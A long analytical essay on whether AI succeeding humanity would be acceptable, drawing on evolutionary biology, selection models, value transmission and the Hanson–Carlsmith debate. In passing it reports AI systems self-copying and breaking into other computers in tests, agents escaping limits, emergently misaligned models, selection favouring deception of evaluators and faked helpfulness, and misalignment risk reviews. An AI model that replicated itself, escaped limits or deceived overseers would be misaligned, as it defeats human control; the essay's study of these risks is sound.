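The oldest known example is a cancer that began in a single dog that lived about 4,000 to 11,000 years ago. The cancer's cells have been dividing ever since, and dogs now pass them on, mainly by mating, on every inhabited continent. The tumours grow on the genitals and seldom kill the dog. Many dogs' immune systems eventually shrink them, and vets can usually cure the rest with chemotherapy.

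The Tasmanian devil's tumour is much younger and far more dangerous. People first noticed it in north-east Tasmania in 1996, and it has since spread across most of the island. Devils pass it on by biting one another's faces, and most die within about a year of developing tumours. Estimates of the population decline range from about two-thirds to more than 80%. In 2014, people found a second transmissible cancer in devils, which had arisen separately. Clams, mussels and other shellfish also have transmissible cancers.

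These tumours are much more closely related to their hosts than any machine is to us. The dog tumour carries a dog's DNA and descends from a dog by an unbroken chain of cell divisions, yet nobody would say that it preserves what matters about dogs. A successionist can fairly reply that a tumour has no mind or values, while an AI system might have both. But in that case, the reason to care about AI systems is any mind or values they have, and their descent from humanity adds little.

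An escaped lineage can stop being a parasite. In bacterial experiments that Rainey describes, mutant cells that exploited their group could help start new groups under the right conditions, much as eggs and sperm start new bodies.

### How separate lineages become one individual

Waring and Wood think human societies have begun an evolutionary transition in individuality, in which things that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger whole. These wholes count as new individuals once they differ from one another, produce new wholes that resemble them, and differ in how many they produce.

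Biologists call a transition fraternal if it joins relatives, as when the descendants of one cell stay together and form an animal. They call it egalitarian if it joins unrelated partners, though the partners may end up unequal. The best-known egalitarian transition is the origin of complex cells, which make up all animals, plants and fungi. It began more than 1.5 billion years ago with a bacterium and an archaeon, a microbe from a separate branch of life. In Rainey's account, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy.

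A free-living bacterium typically has thousands of genes, but human mitochondria have kept only 37. Mitochondria use more than a thousand kinds of protein but carry the instructions for just 13. Some of the missing genes vanished and others moved to the nucleus, which now supplies nearly everything mitochondria need to grow and divide.

Outside conditions can hold partners together before they evolve a bond of their own. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, reports an experiment with 60 small communities of bacteria, each starting with equal numbers of red and green cells. Every 48 hours the researchers discarded half of the communities and used each survivor to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the green cells, which grew faster, had taken over after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an equal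 mix, both colours survived.

Rainey calls an outside arrangement of this kind a scaffold. The experiment shows that a rule imposed from outside can preserve a partner that would otherwise lose. Models suggest that partners can eventually evolve ways of staying together without a scaffold, but the experiment did not show this.

### Three routes for humans and AI

Rainey describes three ways in which AI could affect the units on which human evolution acts. In one, AI persists and changes over time as developers retrain it and keep the improvements, but only humans reproduce. Rainey thinks today's large language models broadly fit this description. They could still influence who has children, for instance by helping people choose partners. If institutions allowed people to have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system, humans would move closer to a transition, but person and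 machine would still not reproduce as a unit.

In another route, AI systems form lineages of their own and then join with humans. They would have to copy themselves, or get people to copy them, and the copies would have to inherit differences that affect how often they are copied. Humans and AI systems would keep reproducing separately while coming to depend on each other, and their interests could conflict.

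Whether present AI systems have started to reproduce on their own depends on what counts as reproduction. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) counts a company running more copies of a model or training a new model on an old one's output. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites tests in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. But a copy made in a test doesn't amount to a lineage unless it persists and produces further copies that inherit its differences. Rainey's description of systems that persist without reproducing therefore still fits best, though less well than it did.

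In the last route, parents pass AI to their children. In Rainey's example from 2023, the law requires everyone to have an AI device and to have its contents copied to a new device for each child. The child would then inherit genes from its parents and an assistant shaped by years of dealing with those parents. Some of this happens already, when parents hand down phones with their apps and subscriptions. Unlike an inherited hammer, an AI device can learn from its owner and respond. Rainey considers this route the clearest candidate for a new kind of individual that starts as something a lineage produces. He also worries that a state or a religious group could use the copying to control what children inherit.

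In 2023 he thought such transitions were "imminently realizable". A government could impose the rule quickly, but selection between families would be slow. If one type of assistant gave families 5% more surviving children and always passed from parent to child, it would take about 94 generations, or some 2,600 years, to spread from 1% of families to half of them. Companies replace their models every few months, and an update sent to every device could erase the inherited differences that selection depends on.

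Businesses might change faster. Rainey points out that companies compete but don't usually have offspring. If an AI system held a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods, somebody could copy it to a new site, where it would recruit staff and run a similar firm. Competition would favour the combinations of AI and staff that copied themselves most reliably, and people would keep their jobs to the extent that they complied with the system.

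According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), Rainey aims to explain how we could recognise such a transition, which people might miss because AI begins as a tool. He does not forecast any of this.

### Why having made AI would not protect us

In every known transition, the parts have lost much of their independence. Rainey warns that if selection came to act on humans and AI together, it would favour whatever made the combination succeed, regardless of where the parts came from. The part best placed to regulate the whole might not be the biological one, and humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Rainey adds that AI's human origin "would confer no protection".

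Rainey had made a similar comparison in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025). According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), that paper suggests that humans might become components of something that AI coordinates.

The comparison with mitochondria supports only part of the warning. It shows that partners can end up very unequal, but not that a creator can end up serving its creation, because neither the archaeon nor the bacterium had produced the other. Transmissible cancers show that a lineage's own product can exploit it, but those tumours never became part of a new individual. Rainey has no example of a lineage that joined its own product in a new individual and ended up serving it, so his warning rests on the general logic of selection.

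A press release distributed by Informationsdienst Wissenschaft gives a more hopeful interpretation, in which great transitions reduced autonomy but led to "more complex and stable forms of organisation". That is true of the wholes, but the parts may do badly, as skin cells do when they die to form the body's outer layer. A new evolutionary individual also would not necessarily have a mind. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks what further organisation a combination of humans and AI would need to count as a single thinker.

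Merger, coexistence and replacement are therefore different outcomes. In a merger, humans and AI reproduce as one unit and people survive as parts of it. In coexistence, they reproduce separately and both last. In replacement, AI systems continue without people. Mitochondria merged with their hosts, and the dog tumour has coexisted with dogs for thousands of years. The devil tumour threatened to wipe out its host, but it would have died out too, because it can't live without devils. None of these is a precedent for a product that survives after replacing its makers. Humans could lose control of their future in a merger or in coexistence, but only replacement would end human lives.

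### Hendrycks's argument from selection

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution would push AI towards replacing humans, or at least dominating them. He starts from two premises. The first is that competition between companies and between armies will leave humans less choice over which AI systems spread, so natural selection will take over. The second is that natural selection usually produces selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads a system at others' expense, whatever the system intends.

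Hendrycks illustrates this with companies that give their AI agents different rules. One agent must never break the law, while another only has to avoid getting caught. The second has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and rivals will copy it. AI systems can also go through many generations in the time humans take for one. Hendrycks means this as a warning. He accepts that selection might favour AI and proposes ways to resist it, including better-designed motives, limits on what AI systems may do, and institutions that reward cooperation.

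The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, object that his definition of natural selection is too loose. It requires only that things vary, that some leave more copies than others, and that copies resemble the originals. Dog breeding meets these conditions and has produced mostly friendly animals. AI development also differs from evolution in the wild because engineers make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from competing systems. Boudry and Friederich argue that even fierce competition need not favour selfishness when people choose what to copy.

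Boudry thinks the important question is who controls reproduction. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* describes house cats as only partly domesticated, because most roam unsupervised. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be very dangerous if they became feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision.

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make nearly the same distinction, between "breeder" scenarios, where people set the goals and control the copying, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. They disagree with Boudry about how near the danger is. They argue that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They want society to act before the evidence is complete, and according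 to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they recommend absolute, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and Singh reply that regulators first need a measurable test of when a system can evolve.

The evidence so far supports Boudry on what is happening now and Müller and colleagues on how quickly it could change. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped their intended limits but had not started a lineage, and Müller and colleagues concede that the copying seen in tests did not result from evolution. However, while dog breeders could see when a dog bit someone, an AI developer may select for deception by accident, because a system that deceives well passes the test.

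### When selection could favour coexistence

Hendrycks's second premise does not always hold. In November 2026, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT published a mathematical model in which selection can favour AI systems that help people. They start with Butler's suggestion that machines would treat us kindly because they need us, and ask when that would be true.

In the model, a family of AI systems sharing the same software and hardware makes copies of itself. Each system either spends all its resources on copying or gives up a share c of them to help people, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour. Each generation has a chance p of a shock, such as a flaw or a power failure, that disables the whole family. People then restore some of the systems, and the family may restore others itself. Helping people works as insurance against these shocks. A family that never helped anyone would grow fastest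 in good times, but the first shock would destroy it if it could not restore itself and people restored only systems that had helped them.

If people offer no reward except restoration, the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours is

F = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − a + R)/(2a − 1)

Here a is the accuracy with which people restore helpful systems and not selfish ones, from ½ (no better than chance) to 1. R is the family's capacity to restore itself divided by people's capacity to restore it. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the protection that selfish systems get for nothing, either because people restore them by mistake or because they can restore themselves. If the formula gives a negative number, selection favours no help at all. With a 2% chance of a shock and a cost of 10%, it gives these results:

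| Accuracy of restoration (a) | AI's own capacity relative to people's (R) | Aligned behaviour (F) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |
| 85% | 0 | none |

Dependence on people is therefore not enough to keep AI systems helpful. If people restored every system alike, selfish families would get the same support without helping, and would outgrow the helpful ones. This is a problem for Butler's hope and for Lee's view of software as a partner. Even with perfect accuracy, all helping in this example stops once the AI family's own capacity reaches about a fifth of people's.

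Some help may also be too little for people to survive. Suppose that helpful activity raises human population growth by b for each unit of AI's influence and selfish activity lowers it by d, that humans would grow at rate g without AI, and that AI's influence can rise to at most E. If AI can outgrow humans without their support, humans and AI both keep growing only if F is greater than

(d − g/E)/(b + d)

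If b and d are equal and g would make up for a fifth of the greatest possible harm, the required share is 40%, twice the best result in the table. Below 40%, the human population eventually shrinks towards zero, even though AI systems still help people some of the time.

The outlook is better if AI can't restore itself at all. If there were fewer people, they could restore fewer systems, and each shock would cut the AI population further. Lo and Zhao prove that such an AI population could not drive humans to extinction if its influence on human growth has a limit.

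Selection can also remove the conditions that favour helping. AI families may do better by investing in their own repairs, or may grow so numerous that human help is spread too thinly to matter. Checking which systems deserve support takes people time and money, while everyone shares the benefit, so in the model people who don't check can outbreed those who do. This last result is unconvincing as a forecast because it treats careful checking as an inherited trait. People can change their minds within a few years, and governments can pay for inspectors out of taxes.

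Penalties for bad behaviour work only within limits. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, inspectors misjudge 10% of systems, helping reduces a system's copies by 10%, and faking help reduces them by 15%. Genuinely helpful systems do best only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56% of a system's copies. Above that range, they lose so much to mistaken penalties that systems that fake help do better. If control then ended and people restored systems indiscriminately, helpful systems would soon decline. If helping reduced copies by 5% per AI generation, and there were 50 AI generations in each human one, a fully helpful type would shrink to about 8% of its former size relative to a selfish type within one human generation.

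Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody has good estimates of the quantities involved. They usually assume that AI behaviour adjusts at once to what selection favours, although their simulations show this could take many human generations. They also assume that the human population would keep growing without AI. Where birth rates have fallen below replacement, g is negative, and people would need more help than the formula gives for a growing population.

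Chance also affects the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations of a world in which a larger human population can restore more AI systems. The runs differed only in when shocks struck. In 52% of them, AI systems became helpful enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing. In one of the other runs, too few shocks struck early on to hold the AI population back, and humans dwindled towards extinction. Natural selection was at work in both kinds of run, so we can't predict the outcome from the fact that the process is natural.

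## How human values are passed on and whether AI would carry them

If selection left AI systems in charge of the world, a successionist might still accept the outcome as long as those systems carried on human values. Whether they could depends on what those values are and how people acquire them. A child learns rules from her society, but she also has motives that make her care about rules at all.

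### Where moral motives come from

In *Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality* (2011), Chudek and Henrich argue that culture shaped these motives by changing which people did well. A norm is a standard of behaviour that a community shares and enforces. They use "norm psychology" to mean the evolved abilities and feelings that help people learn norms, follow them and react when others break them.

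In their account, once people depended on learning from one another, they benefited from doing what their neighbours did. Returning to the same camp or using the same gesture for a viper helped everyone, so selection favoured people who quickly noticed and adopted common behaviour. Communities then started to enforce some of this behaviour through gossip, punishment and refusal to help. Shame kept people out of trouble, and pride rewarded them for living up to the group's ideals. People who came to value a rule for its own sake also avoided serious mistakes about when they could get away with breaking it.

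A simple calculation shows why this process does not guarantee good norms. Suppose that following a norm costs a person c, that a share p of the group follows it and punishes those who don't, and that an offender would lose k if everyone else punished. Following the norm pays if

pk > c

If c is 2 and k is 5, the norm persists once more than 40% of people follow it, and below that it dies out. The condition leaves out any benefit to the group, because people who break the norm also share that benefit. Punishment can therefore keep a harmful custom going as easily as a useful one. Chudek and Henrich's examples include deforming infants' skulls and eating the dead in a way that spreads disease.

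The calculation assumes that people will punish, although punishing others puts the punisher at a disadvantage. *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* offers one solution with a mathematical model in which norm psychology evolves through competition between groups if either norms require people to punish or people tend to do what most others do.

Some of the evidence for norm psychology comes from comparisons with other apes, such as the finding that chimpanzees skip pointless steps that children copy. Brain scans also show that cooperating, or punishing in the locally approved way, activates the same reward circuits as receiving money. But people have to learn to value money, so they may also learn to find following norms rewarding, and the scans don't show that selection built a special mechanism for it. This fits Cecilia Heyes's view that norm psychology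 is largely a product of culture.

Other researchers explain kindness to strangers as a mismatch. They argue that people evolved to cooperate in small, stable groups of relatives, and that the same instincts now lead them to help strangers in cities, much as an evolved taste for fat leads people to overeat when fatty food is plentiful. Chudek and Henrich reply that foragers often dealt with non-relatives and people they met only briefly, and that the mismatch theory cannot explain why cooperation varies so much. In experimental games, fairness varies with how much a society relies on markets, and generosity keeps developing until people reach their mid-twenties. This is good evidence that people learn much of what they consider fair, though evolved instincts could still be part of the motive.

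Cultural group selection is meant to explain why helpful norms became so common when punishment can preserve almost any norm. Groups with helpful norms may win wars, raise more children, attract migrants or be copied by other groups. This requires groups to differ, and they differ more in culture than in genes. Adrian Bell, Richerson and McElreath estimated in 2009 that differences between neighbouring countries accounted for about 8% of cultural variation but only about 0.5% of genetic variation. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records from New Guinea to estimate that between about 2% and 31% of groups died out in each generation. At those rates, a helpful custom would have needed at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way.

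The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that societies do not reproduce as organisms do. He also points out that leaders often coerce or mislead people into making sacrifices, so we need not suppose that people evolved to make them.

Humans may also have domesticated themselves. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2021) list this among the main hypotheses about how genes and culture together produced cooperation. Richard Wrangham thinks that groups of men killed violent bullies for hundreds of thousands of years, which left a calmer population. Modern humans have smaller faces and lighter brows than their ancestors, much as dogs differ from wolves. In a Siberian experiment that began in 1959, researchers bred only the tamest foxes, and some of the descendants developed floppy ears and curly tails. But Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that these foxes came from Canadian fur farms, where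 people had been breeding them for decades and some of the traits had already appeared. Softer food could also have made human faces smaller. And if Wrangham is right, people became less hot-tempered because others were good at planning killings, so the change is poor evidence that humans grew kinder.

### What parents pass on

Parents are one source of children's values. In 1982 Cavalli-Sforza, Feldman and two colleagues published a survey of Stanford students, their parents and their friends. Students resembled their parents most in religion and politics, and mothers had an especially strong influence on their children's religion. Tamariz and colleagues found a similar pattern in Australia more than forty years later.

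Even so, a society's values can change quickly while children go on resembling their parents. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman modelled this with four probabilities. Let b₃ be the chance that a child adopts a belief if both parents hold it, b₂ the chance if only the mother does, b₁ if only the father does, and b₀ if neither does. If people choose partners without regard to the belief, and a share p of parents hold it, the share of children who adopt it is

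p' = b₃p² + (b₂ + b₁)p(1 − p) + b₀(1 − p)²

Suppose a child has an 80% chance of adopting a belief if both parents hold it, 60% or 40% if only one does, depending on which parent, and 10% if neither does. Children of two believers are then eight times as likely to believe as children of two unbelievers. Yet a belief that 90% of people hold falls to 74% after one generation and 57% after three, and eventually settles at about 41%, even though the resemblance between parents and children stays strong throughout.

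Some of that resemblance is genetic. Researchers estimate how much by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with non-identical twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. They calculate how strongly a trait correlates within each type of twin pair, then double the gap between the two correlations to get a rough estimate of how much of the variation between people is genetic. If identical twins correlate at 0.6 and non-identical twins at 0.4, genes explain about 40% of the variation and a shared upbringing about 20%. The method assumes that families and friends treat identical twins no more alike than non-identical twins in ways that affect the trait.

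The influence of upbringing seems to fade with age. In 2005 Laura Koenig and colleagues asked adult male twins in Minnesota how religious they were and how religious they had been as children. Genes explained about 12% of the differences in remembered childhood religiousness and 44% in adult religiousness, while the share due to a common upbringing fell from 56% to 18%. Memories of childhood may be unreliable, but in 2009 Peter Hatemi and colleagues found a similar pattern in political attitudes, with no detectable genetic influence until about age 20, when many people leave home.

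Successionists can use these findings to argue that human children are not faithful copies of their parents either. But the findings also suggest that inherited temperament, which AI systems lack, affects which values people keep once nobody is making them go to church.

### A child's upbringing and a model's training

Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. People or other AI systems then rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. Some companies also write down principles and train the model to follow them, as Anthropic does for its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution.

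Some of these methods resemble the ways children acquire values:

| Source of values | In a child | Nearest equivalent in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| evolved motives | distress at others' pain, shame, a wish for company | none at the start |
| attachment | years of depending on particular people and loving them | no clear equivalent |
| sanctions | praise and blame from people she has to live with | ratings of its answers |
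| example | seeing what people do, even when it costs them | descriptions and sample answers |
| explicit teaching | rules, stories and arguments | written principles |

The example row may be the most misleading. A model that predicts text well has to predict what both bigots and saints would write, so its first stage of training gives it broad knowledge of human values without committing it to any. Later training has to select among those values, but it rewards whatever looks good to the people or systems rating the model's answers. Children also learn to look good to others, but they usually love some of the people they are trying to impress.

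Nobody has shown that love or shame is the only basis for morality. A machine might come to care about people in some other way, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. Guilbeault and colleagues describe an active debate over whether current AI systems could have feelings comparable to those that come with a human body. Even if they can't, they might still act reliably on good values. That would be enough for some purposes, such as giving medical advice, but not for continuing whatever is valuable about human experience.

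Children and AI systems also differ in who teaches them values. Millions of households raise children in different ways, and a child with cruel parents may also learn from a kind aunt. A few companies choose the training for AI systems that people use all over the world, so a single mistake could affect every copy of a model.

### What values AI systems have now

Tests suggest that language models reflect the values of some populations more than others. In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues asked a GPT model questions from the World Values Survey and compared its answers with those of people in 65 countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less the model's answers resembled those of its people. An AI successor with such values would carry on the values of some people much more than those of others.

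Later work casts doubt on whether such surveys measure anything stable. In 2025 Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models' apparent cultural preferences changed when the questions were presented differently. A model that resembled a culture on some issues did not reliably resemble it on others. In the same year, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models ranked possible outcomes more consistently than smaller ones did when they had to choose between pairs of outcomes. Both findings could be right, because a model can be consistent within one kind of test and still behave differently in another.

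Conversation also affects the values a model expresses. In a 2025 study of hundreds of thousands of conversations with Claude, Anthropic researchers found that it often echoed the values users expressed and openly resisted them in about 3% of cases. Echoing users' values may be polite, since most of those values are harmless, but it makes it harder to tell which values the model would act on by itself.

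A little extra training can change a model much more. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code given to users without warning. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a course. The model seems to have learned what kind of character would secretly write bad code, and to have acted like that character in other situations. These experiments used older models, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

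Developers also have trouble checking what values a model has. They call a model misaligned if it pursues goals that conflict with their intentions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

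Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both hidden and present in all their behaviour. It relies on experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It says that two of these, the adversarial training and the analysis, make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one only if they would not all fail together. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and a model that did so could undermine more than one of these reasons at once.

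METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

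This kind of reassurance doesn't help successionists. If a system is safe because it can't yet do much harm, we can learn little from its good record about how it would behave if it controlled the world. A successor would need far greater abilities, so people would have to trust its values, which nobody can yet verify well enough.

### Hanson's argument that human values would drift anyway

Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, expects AI systems to develop values different from ours, but he expects the same of our biological descendants. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he argues that human values have changed enormously over history and would keep changing without AI, perhaps faster than before. Genetic engineering and mind-reading technology could alter them further. He thinks reason has had only a modest influence on these changes, so they are mostly value drift, meaning change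 between generations that nobody chose or endorsed.

Even without AI, our descendants would take power from us. In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson points out that younger generations have always grown more capable than their living ancestors, adopted new values despite their ancestors' disapproval, and won most conflicts with them. Ancestors have still made great sacrifices to help their descendants prosper. He expects AI to continue this pattern, and argues that stopping it would require one generation to gain unprecedented power over later ones.

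Hanson also expects AI systems to inherit a great deal from us. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he defines a person's genes as whatever in them shapes their behaviour and that of their descendants. By this definition, most human "genes" have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He argues that companies are giving AI systems human tendencies towards friendship, humour, law and inquiry so that they fit into human society, and that those systems will pass these on when they help to build their successors. He concludes that AI systems are "literally our descendants".

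He explains the fear of AI as a misplaced instinct. People evolved to side with their own group against rivals who already exist, and they apply that instinct to beings who don't exist yet. He compares this to forbidding anyone to leave Earth because people living in space might one day outnumber those who stayed. Both groups would be our descendants, so he sees no reason to favour either in advance.

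Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, uses this reasoning against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had just published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his summary, they argue that training a mind tells us little about what it will want once it is powerful, that most of the things it might want would lead it to kill us, and that few possible minds feel joy or have anything else of value. He replies that the same argument would count against any descendants whom selection or training had changed, including human ones.

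Some people argue that AI will change faster. Hanson replies that cultural change is fast too, and that how much the creatures involved experience should matter, not how many years pass. Others say that human desires are harder to reshape, but he thinks culture already makes people quite pliable. He also doubts that people would get only one early chance to influence AI, since they might have a long time to respond to its behaviour and reward what they liked.

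### Is AI drift any worse?

In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes Hanson's challenge seriously but thinks Hanson infers too quickly that AI systems that fit into the human economy would have human-like values. An employee can do a job well without sharing the firm's ideals. Hanson thinks law and competition do more than goodwill to keep the peace among people. Carlsmith replies that the law may not protect people once AI systems hold most of the physical power.

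Carlsmith then accepts, for the sake of argument, that future humans would drift until their world seemed worthless to us even after we had thought about it carefully. It would not follow that we should be content with AI drift. Anyone who cared about the future would have a reason to influence human values more, though that prospect makes him uneasy too. Hanson's comparison supports the conclusion that the two futures are equally bad at least as well as it supports the conclusion that both are acceptable.

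The comparison is appealing largely because we are glad that the ancient Greeks did not fix our values. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because nearly everyone is glad to have the values they have. Beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that we had not fixed theirs. He suggests asking whether the Greeks themselves would be glad after reflection. If we could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, he would have been mistaken by his own standards to prevent its abolition. But Hanson can't easily use this reply, because he denies that reason did much to change human values.

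The evidence for this comparison is thinnest on **how much values change**. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be by us. People have changed their minds about who deserves justice, but parents in every age have grieved for their children. Each human generation starts with much the same evolved motives, which probably limits how much values can change. AI systems don't start with those motives, though developers could deliberately give them similar ones.

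Differences between humans may matter more than this suggests. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith considers the fear that even slightly wrong values would ruin the future if a powerful enough system pursued them to the extreme. That argument would also count against most people's values, since friends who agree about everyday kindness may want very different things for the universe. He concludes that the danger comes partly from giving anyone so much power, and that good values need enough power behind them to be protected, but not control over everything. A reader commenting on the essay argues, in Hanson's favour, that we would have to regret ordinary population growth if adding people with different values were always bad for us.

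*How values change* also matters. A daughter who gives up her father's prejudice because an argument persuaded her has changed for a reason he might come to accept. If a company's advertising had changed her, he would have more cause to complain, even if she ended up with the same view. Carlsmith's *On the abolition of man* discusses C. S. Lewis's version of this distinction. Lewis compared traditional teachers to old birds teaching young ones to fly, because they passed on standards they themselves tried to live by. He feared that future "conditioners" would be more like poultry-keepers, shaping the young for purposes the young knew nothing about.

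Lewis's worry applies to the people who train AI as well as to succession. A developer who tries to help a model recognise what is good is closer to Lewis's old bird, while one who makes it agreeable in order to sell subscriptions is closer to his poultry-keeper. Hanson objects to attempts to "brainwash" AI into loving us. Carlsmith replies that choosing which of two people to create doesn't brainwash either of them, but he admits that the problem is more serious with present training because it doesn't create a mind from scratch.

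If Hanson is right that reason played little part in past changes, the human process has been worse than most of us like to think. Even so, people affected by a change could sometimes object to it and correct it. Slaves rebelled and escaped, campaigners published slaves' testimony, and voters and soldiers eventually acted on it. This ability does not guarantee good values, but it gives people harmed by a mistake some chance to correct it.

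Hanson's reply doesn't account for how quickly AI generations could pass. Suppose that each new generation, of people or of AI systems, keeps 99% of the values of the one before. After one human generation, people still have 99% of the original values. If AI goes through 50 generations in that time, it keeps 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Each AI generation may have experienced as much as a human one, but the people who have to live with the result have had only one generation to notice and respond. If the AI systems are also in control, people may be unable to do anything about it.

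This is a reason to slow value drift without forbidding it. A commenter in *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* suggests working out what we think about value drift before allowing much of it, since even a long delay would be short compared with a future of a billion years. The commenter admits the risk that we never make progress and permanently stifle the future. Hanson's warning about unprecedented power also applies, because whoever enforced the delay would need a great deal of power.

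Hanson is right that the objection about strange values applies to future humans as well as to AI. If a government genetically engineered its citizens to be permanently obedient, that would be as bad as many forms of AI succession, even though the citizens would still be human. But he has not shown that drift in AI values would be no worse than ordinary drift in human values. Nobody knows how far AI values would move, and people would probably have less chance to correct them.

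### What "descendant" could mean

Hanson's claim that AI systems are our descendants depends on his broad definition of genes. AI systems inherit no DNA from us, but many are our cultural descendants because they learned from human writing. They could also be our descendants in the sense of sharing our values, but his definition cannot establish that they do. If they lost the tendencies towards love and liberty that he lists, they would no longer carry those "genes", no matter who had built them.

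Many people care a great deal about genetic descent, but it passes on fewer of their own values than they may expect. If a child's religious outlook correlates at 0.5 with a parent's, and only parents pass it on, the correlation with a great-great-grandparent's is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. A genetic descendant, like the dog tumour, may preserve nothing we value, and so may a cultural one.

Shared values are a better reason than descent to trust a successor with power. We could reasonably prefer kind aliens to cruel great-grandchildren as rulers of the future. But sharing our values has to mean more than agreeing with our present opinions, since some of those are probably wrong. A successor would also have to care about the people its decisions affected and be willing to learn from their objections.

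Parents love children who reject their values, and they are right to. Being someone's child is a reason to receive care, but it doesn't qualify the child to run the household. If an AI system can suffer, we have a reason to treat it well whether or not it descends from us. Carlsmith notes that even Yudkowsky, whom Hanson accuses of prejudice against machines, is willing to care about the welfare of silicon minds.

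## Whether a natural process is an acceptable one

Nobody can yet verify the values of a powerful AI system, so anyone who defends AI succession today needs other grounds. One argument is that succession would continue the coevolution of humans and tools that made us, so people should accept it. The premise is factual but the conclusion is about values, and philosophers have argued about that kind of inference for nearly three hundred years.

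### From "is" to "ought"

In 1740 David Hume complained, in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, that writers on morality move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining how. He wrote that "ought" adds something new, so the writer should give a reason for it. Facts can still matter to morality. A mushroom being poisonous is a good reason not to serve it, but only because we also think we shouldn't poison people. The argument for succession likewise needs the premise that people should accept whatever continues the process that made them.

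John Stuart Mill's essay *On Nature*, published in 1874 after his death, examines the premise that what is natural is acceptable. If "natural" means obeying the laws of nature, everything people do is natural, since a person who swallows poison obeys the same laws as one who eats dinner. "Nature" can also mean whatever happens without human intervention. In that sense AI is not natural, and neither are ploughing and wearing clothes. Nature in this sense also starves, burns and freezes people, so anyone who took it as a model would be wicked.

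Mill thought people who tell us to follow nature may mean something more sensible, that we should study it. Someone crossing a narrow bridge without a railing, for example, does well to think about balance. Studying the history of people and their tools can likewise show us how dependence on a technology develops, but we have to decide for ourselves whether to welcome that dependence.

The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, reached a similar conclusion in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. He accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but pointed out that immoral ones had too: "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." He also warned that "fittest" sounds like "best" but means only best suited to the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest organisms there might be lichens and the microbes that turn snow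 red. By the same reasoning, AI systems that outcompeted people would be the fittest in conditions that companies and armies had created, and might be no better than people in any other way. Huxley concluded that societies make moral progress by combating the evolutionary process.

In his 1898 address *Evolution and Ethics*, the philosopher John Dewey questioned the sharp division Huxley's lecture had drawn between evolution and morality. He argued that people are part of nature, so their efforts to protect the weak are too. Successionists may prefer this view to Huxley's, but it helps their opponents equally, since resisting succession would also be natural.

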